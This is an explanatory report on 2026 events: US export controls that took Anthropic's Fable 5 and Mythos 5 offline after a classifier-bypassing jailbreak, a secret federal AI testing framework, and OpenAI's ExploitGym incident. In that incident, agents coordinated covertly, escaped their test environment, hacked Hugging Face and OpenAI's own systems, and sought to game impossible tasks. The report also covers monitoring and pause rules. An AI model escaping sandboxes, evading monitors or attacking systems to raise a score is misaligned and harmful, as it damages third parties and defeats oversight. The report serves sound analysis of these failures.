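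Trump gave up little by including the disclaimer about licensing. As Just Security notes, he could not lawfully have created a compulsory system without a statute, and he cited none. The Commerce Department did have a statute it could use, although Congress had written it to control exports.

### From shutdown to approval

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to the extract in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company had to apply for a licence before sending either model to "any destination worldwide" or giving access to any foreign person, "wherever located". The requirement covered a bank in Toronto, a French exchange student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers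 but kept its older models available.

| Date in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Everyone | Partners in Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Everyone, with stricter filters | Approved US organisations, with more partners to follow |

Officials probably expected the global shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and used export law because it was available. It quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. That remark supports the argument, because an American hacker would threaten those systems as much as a foreign one.

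On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited the talks with "significant progress". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which was still offline, but Lutnick knew exactly who would have it. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had warned that barring them could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

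Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

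In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It would provide staff and computing power for government testing as well. Anthropic had done some of this voluntarily for nearly two years, but now its most valuable products could go offline again if Lutnick decided it was not cooperating enough.

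### How serious was the jailbreak?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused.

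Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government, had found no universal jailbreak.

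Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic says it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique bypassed only this margin.

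These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because a trick that gets an easy request past a classifier might also work for a harder one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders cannot check this without Amazon's prompts. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the finding of flaws. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code 18 days later, and the ability to write exploits was its main reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April.

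Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if the government acted on its researchers' warning. That suggests the researchers were sincere, though they may have overestimated the danger.

The government has said very little about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, for instance if the centre reached this view only after the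 shutdown. If it already held the view on 12 June, the government overrode its own specialists or had other evidence.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. The classifier thus did little to stop people from finding those vulnerabilities. It improved security only if the technique could have reached something worse, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it could. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

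### GPT-5.6 waits for permission

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

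OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen an order take two of Anthropic's models offline overnight. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the order to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

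Fear may not be the whole explanation. An OpenAI executive told Politico, as quoted by Just Security, that the company wanted mandatory evaluations and that no laboratory should make such decisions alone. A large company can also benefit from a process that smaller rivals struggle to enter. In September, Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's next major model, Astra, "productive".

### The secret framework

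The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, within Trump's deadline. At a meeting that month, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies outside the meeting complained that they knew too little about the review to volunteer for it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that take part and can see the rules.

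CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the outcome of a review or even say that one took place.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because a hacker could learn from the test questions and a developer could train a model to do badly on them to escape the "covered" label. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details should stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It also argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of the tests, which is to give people outside the company a second opinion they can trust. Secret tests can still find dangerous flaws, but the article seems right about public confidence, because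 people outside can't tell whether the tests found any.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also wanted the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. It narrowed its request in September, but on 30 October the government withheld everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and said no part of any of them could be separated out and released. One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal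 in early November, and nothing suggests the White House has relented since.

### Is this licensing?

People with very different politics think the administration is creating a licensing system in practice. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, the writer recalled predicting that the order would make pre-approval compulsory in practice, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Center for American Progress used almost the same phrase.

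The claim was literally true for 18 days in June, at least for foreign users, because Lutnick's letter required a licence. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI then held back a finished product until officials cleared it.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June without needing approval, after the government helped test its safeguards. The administration intervened only after the launch, and it is not known to have sent a similar letter to any other AI developer. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request. The framework may contain no power to reject a model, but this can't be checked because the framework is secret.

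On balance, the critics are right about the largest American developers. They have no legal duty to ask permission, but they know they could lose a model overnight if they release it against the government's wishes, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can't risk losing its best model that way. The claim is weaker for a small company that officials have never contacted, or for a foreign developer that doesn't need anything from the US government.

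A proper licence would in some ways be better for the companies, because they would know what they had to prove and could normally rely on the result. Instead, Lutnick can withdraw Anthropic's approval if "circumstances change", and OpenAI has no published document showing what GPT-5.6 passed. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the two companies also had to negotiate with many agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other.

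Like most AI rules, the system is aimed at releases. The June letter also restricted internal deployment, but the restriction depended on nationality. An American engineer at Anthropic could lawfully keep using Mythos 5, while a British colleague could not.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against exports that could reach the military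 intelligence services of certain countries.

Export control law covers a model's weights, its trained parameters, fairly well. If Anthropic sent them to Beijing, that would look like an ordinary export of technology. But a customer in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question gets only an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

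Commerce could reply that answers can carry a model's abilities abroad. In distillation, a rival collects huge numbers of answers and trains its own model on them, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in its machine-readable form does not count as an export, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

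The letter's worldwide reach is even harder to justify. The rule on military intelligence applies to listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered people from every foreign country, including Canada and Kenya. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that models with such offensive abilities could plausibly help foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person.

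Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later analyses, written once the letter's text was public, are more sceptical and probably more reliable.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a small company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little to overturn, so a court may never rule on the directive. Legion's founder has since supported the lawsuit over the secret framework in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026).

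### Free speech

In the 1990s, EFF helped establish in court that computer code is a form of speech, after the government used export controls to stop programmers from publishing encryption software. EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same First Amendment problem, because people need these tools to express themselves and share knowledge. Legion makes a related argument in its lawsuit, that the models count as "informational materials", which are protected by a separate law on economic sanctions.

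The comparison is imperfect because the programmers wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells access to a service. EFF's argument would be stronger for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Fable 5's users may have a better claim than Anthropic, since they lost a source of information, but how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers is unsettled.

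The First Amendment also forbids officials from punishing a company for what it says, even by means that would otherwise be lawful. Whether that happened here depends on why the administration acted.

### Favouritism

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. In February, Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited the military's use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a California court found one version of the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld another in September. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

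Hegseth's reaction is suspicious, but Commerce made the decision, and other facts also suggest that the motive was not revenge. The warning came from Anthropic's own investor. Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back too, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. The case against revenge depends heavily on whether officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, as Sacks says. If they did, the two companies were treated the same until Anthropic refused. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention any such request. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office. They also asked for the technical evaluations and an explanation of why models with similar abilities remained on sale. Kessler's testimony a month later answered few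 of their questions.

Even if the administration acted honestly in June, a future decision could be corrupt and nobody outside would know. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or delaying a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Companies already have reason to seek officials' favour. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised clients to approach the agencies early to position themselves as trusted partners.

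A published standard would make favouritism easier to detect. It would have to require more than showing that a model can be jailbroken, because every current model can be, and Anthropic was right that applying that test to everyone would stop nearly all releases. The company has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low for added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high for ease, since by Anthropic's description it amounted to asking the model to fix some code. A developer and a regulator could argue about such scores in court, which they cannot do with a secret rule.

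### The case for a power to stop releases

Suppose Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, and anyone could have used Fable 5 to hack into hospitals over that weekend. Writing a regulation would have taken months, while Lutnick's letter had the model offline the same evening. Because Fable 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled, switching it off ended access. Anthropic believed its safeguards were adequate and had a great deal of money at stake. A company in that position should not be the only judge of whether its product stays on sale.

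Anthropic agrees in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and repeated in the statement announcing the shutdown that this should happen through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party two days before the letter arrived. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

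Like any veto, a shutdown order will sometimes be a mistake, and a mistaken one does harm. Security experts cited by EFF complained that defenders had lost their best tool for finding flaws while attackers kept models nearly as good. Sobhan reports that some lawmakers in Europe called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI. If they succeed, the US government will have less influence over the next dangerous model.

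The government needs to act quickly only at the start. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote to overrule the president. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have sent his letter at 5:21 that Friday. If the law had also given him a week to justify the letter in court, a judge would have had Amazon's report by 19 June, eleven days before Lutnick lifted the controls.

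## The OpenAI cyber test that broke into Hugging Face

The export controls of June 2026 applied to models that customers were already using. Eleven days after Lutnick lifted them, OpenAI's models, including one it never intended to release, left their test environment during an internal security test. They entered other companies' systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this, but some of its staff had seen warning signs since late May, and the company could have stopped the test at any time.

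### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, copies of a model that can run commands and work unattended for long periods. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on an experimental research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

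OpenAI (2026) explained that it had made the models less likely to refuse and left out the classifiers that block hacking because it wanted to estimate the models' "maximal cyber capabilities". When a model refuses to write an attack, the tester can't tell what a hacker with a good jailbreak could get it to do.

This reasoning is sound for refusals but not for monitoring, which need not change a model's score. OpenAI already had systems that scanned a model's written reasoning as it worked and flagged dangerous plans. It did not run them on these tests because it had concentrated them on its internal coding agents and main training runs, which it considered riskier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found afterwards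 that its models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Those might also have lowered the test scores, so there was some argument for leaving them out.

Part of the trouble came from the tasks, which included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. Some of these were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness in question, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score them. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack gained them nothing.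 Even a reviewer who knew nothing about hacking could have asked what a very persistent model would do with an impossible task.

OpenAI does not appear to have required any special approval for the test, which its technical report called "routine testing". The Preparedness Framework's requirement for safeguards during development did not yet apply. It covers models that might be Critical, and OpenAI first made that judgment on 7 August, about a model called Astra. The company's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the response to the incident, but there is no sign that either had considered the test beforehand. The test probably received less scrutiny than an American university would give a psychology study that showed volunteers upsetting photographs.

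### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that led to a wider response |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the research network | Advised that the test need not stop |
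| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service, which had crashed the night before | Took the service offline and began closing the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The leaders of the response did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |
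| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones from Hugging Face's investigation | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |

On 27 June, the decision whether to stop the test fell to whoever was on call. The responders knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network, but they also knew the test was about hacking, which may have made strange activity look normal. It is unclear who could have overruled them. Two months later, OpenAI still listed "clarify decision rights" among its plans, including the right to pause or end an activity and to approve restarting it. If the responders had to work out who was in charge during the alert, that may help explain why they left the test running.

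Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after 7 July. Resuming on that date was probably the worse mistake. By then, OpenAI's security staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and OpenAI began running the same research model again. A day later, its agents had reached the internet again by another route.

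The incident then grew quickly. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents joined the forbidden exchange of messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and removed the intruders, but it could not stop the test because it did not know the attack was part of one. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said that the company did not know which model was behind it and had informed law enforcement. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

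After reading the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own tests continued for two more days, until the agents set off an alert by breaking further into its network. For three days, the people who could have stopped the test knew about the attack but did not connect it to the agents they controlled.

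OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day, 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies had demanded details and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. OpenAI did not disclose the 27 June alert or the on-call decision until its report of 26 August, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* pointed out.

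This account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved, but their remit did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and may learn more. A new law might not make companies disclose more about such tests, since a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would exempt "structured testing" from its incident-reporting requirement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

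### The rules for stopping

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by shutting down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which workloads could restart. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

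OpenAI's two-week training pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and tests soon went ahead, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. In mid-August, a significant number of other workloads were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to environments with stronger isolation. It moved its safety research first.

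Most importantly, OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to prove the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

This reverses the burden of proof. The responders on 27 June could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would have required a good reason to continue. The rule will sometimes halt harmless work, but OpenAI had to rebuild a whole research cluster after the July incident, which must have been a much bigger loss than a few idle hours.

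Pausing a test within an hour of detection would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to reach Hugging Face's servers, but it may be too slow for a later model. The rule also relies on employees to interrupt their colleagues' work, so OpenAI is building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. Monitoring now applies to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. That is a substantial expense for a company that is always short of computing power, and a competitor that skips monitoring can do more research with the same machines.

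None of these rules requires anyone to approve a dangerous test before it starts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, comes closer. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board's committee. But ExploitGym was part of the research stage, which comes before both reviews. At that stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to keep experiments safe.

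### The September pause

In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The two agencies involved found no sign of damage or of access to non-public information.

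A more recent incident prompted the pause. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access from a training environment that should have had none, and had contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

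OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than a week later. It had used a great deal of computing power to run agents that tried to break out of its training environments. After July it had cut many of the environments' outside connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and decided to train frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

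Those are reasonable grounds for restarting, and cutting off the internet goes further than another round of repairs. But OpenAI had already spent two weeks hardening its systems in the summer, and a model got out anyway. OpenAI alone again judged whether its work was good enough. Outsiders could read the evidence only when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

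### The same accident elsewhere

Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed a similar testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One of Anthropic's cases involved Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model initially believed it was in a simulation and continued to believe this despite evidence that it was on the live internet, which Anthropic called "motivated reasoning".

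*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks suspected escapes. The system ends the task and then alerts a human, whereas under OpenAI's rule, people check the alert first and stop the work if they can't clear it. Stopping the task first seems better suited to fast models, provided that staff don't switch the system off after too many false alarms.

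Some accidents happened without any ingenuity from the model. The evaluator Irregular ran a test in which OpenAI's models had to attack a fictional target, and told them they had no internet access. But Irregular had connected the test to the internet by mistake, and the target happened to have the same name as a real website. OpenAI reported that a model broke into the real website. A routine check of the network settings before the test could have prevented this.

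According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Faking a result is much less serious than breaking into a company. But several developers had the same kind of accident within a few months, so OpenAI's management cannot be the whole explanation.

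### What can one company achieve by pausing?

Not all of OpenAI's rivals slowed down. In the week OpenAI announced its first pause, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic did pause, but both it and OpenAI were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings. Nolan suggests that the two companies were competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable product.

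OpenAI's research environment was unsafe, so stopping work there reduced the danger to Hugging Face and everyone else, whatever Meta did. With GPT-2, by contrast, other groups could cancel out OpenAI's restraint by releasing a copy. A pause by one company also does much less to delay the arrival of models that can carry out such attacks. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to catch up soon.

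Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore raised the possibility of a joint slowdown. Sam Altman said on a podcast on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace AI development, according to Forkast. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

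Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He has a stake in the idea, since his nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the letter, but his criticism is fair. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart, and no competitor could check that it had stopped. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism. "Lawful" matters because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, which is one reason the companies need the government's help.

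Some people distrust the companies' motives. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* mentions a rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter, and calls it a conspiracy theory. Even if the rumour is false, leading companies have something to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, so people who don't work for them would need to scrutinise its terms.

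Another objection is that the danger is overstated. OpenAI had told its models to hack, given them impossible tasks, and removed safeguards that customers' versions have. The company called the result an "outlier scenario". Redwood Research, which helped to investigate, attributed the agents' behaviour to the pursuit of a high score rather than a longer-term scheme. Hugging Face lost limited internal data, and nobody has reported lasting harm to its users.

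These facts make the incident less alarming as evidence about ordinary chatbots. They are less reassuring about experiments, because companies routinely test their newest models with reduced safeguards, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers would have been the same whatever the reason for it. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. That prediction is a guess, and incidents that have come to light since count against it.

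President Trump objects to slowing down because the United States is competing with China. After the September pause he said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", that fears about AI were overblown, and that the United States was leading China by a lot. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, OpenAI's two training pauses, which lasted about three weeks in total, were too short to erase that lead. A joint slowdown of a year might erase it, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

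The slowdown would work only if Chinese developers joined it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial models refused to process the hackers' commands because the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. No agreement among American companies would have affected that model. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety, which is a start but still far from a joint limit on training.

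At home, Trump prefers to let companies regulate themselves. The accord that he and six companies signed on 29 September commits the companies to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord has no rule on when a company must stop a test or who can order it to stop.

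## OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-6 Astra and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's own assessment found could break into well-protected computer systems with nobody guiding it. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI and five other companies signed their accord with President Trump, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. The US government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, but its secret framework does not require anyone to publish the result, so the main public evidence on both decisions is OpenAI's own rules and tests.

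### From test to decision

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks whether its models have biological and chemical, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research) abilities. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of tracked abilities in 2025, so a chatbot like the one in the Zurich experiment would not trigger the framework, however persuasive it was.

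Staff begin with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing. If it has, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent that and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards.

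The framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. One of the two ways to reach the higher threshold, Critical, involves zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
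| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards strong enough for the greater danger |
| During development | Strict security, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards whatever the release plans, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what would be adequate |

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, considers the committee's power to halt a release a critical responsibility that the nonprofit managed to keep. In its announcements of GPT-6 Astra on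 1 and 3 September, OpenAI did not say what the group recommended or whether the committee took a view.

If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own safeguards in that area. People who want to do harm can then use the other model, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public less. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, and the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information that shows this.

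The Brown students made a similar argument for publishing their copy of GPT-2. OpenAI's version is flawed because the minimum level of safeguards depends on the competitor with the weakest ones. If that competitor has almost none, OpenAI could be "more protective" with very few. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. In its September announcements, the company argued that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient in themselves and did not rely on this clause.

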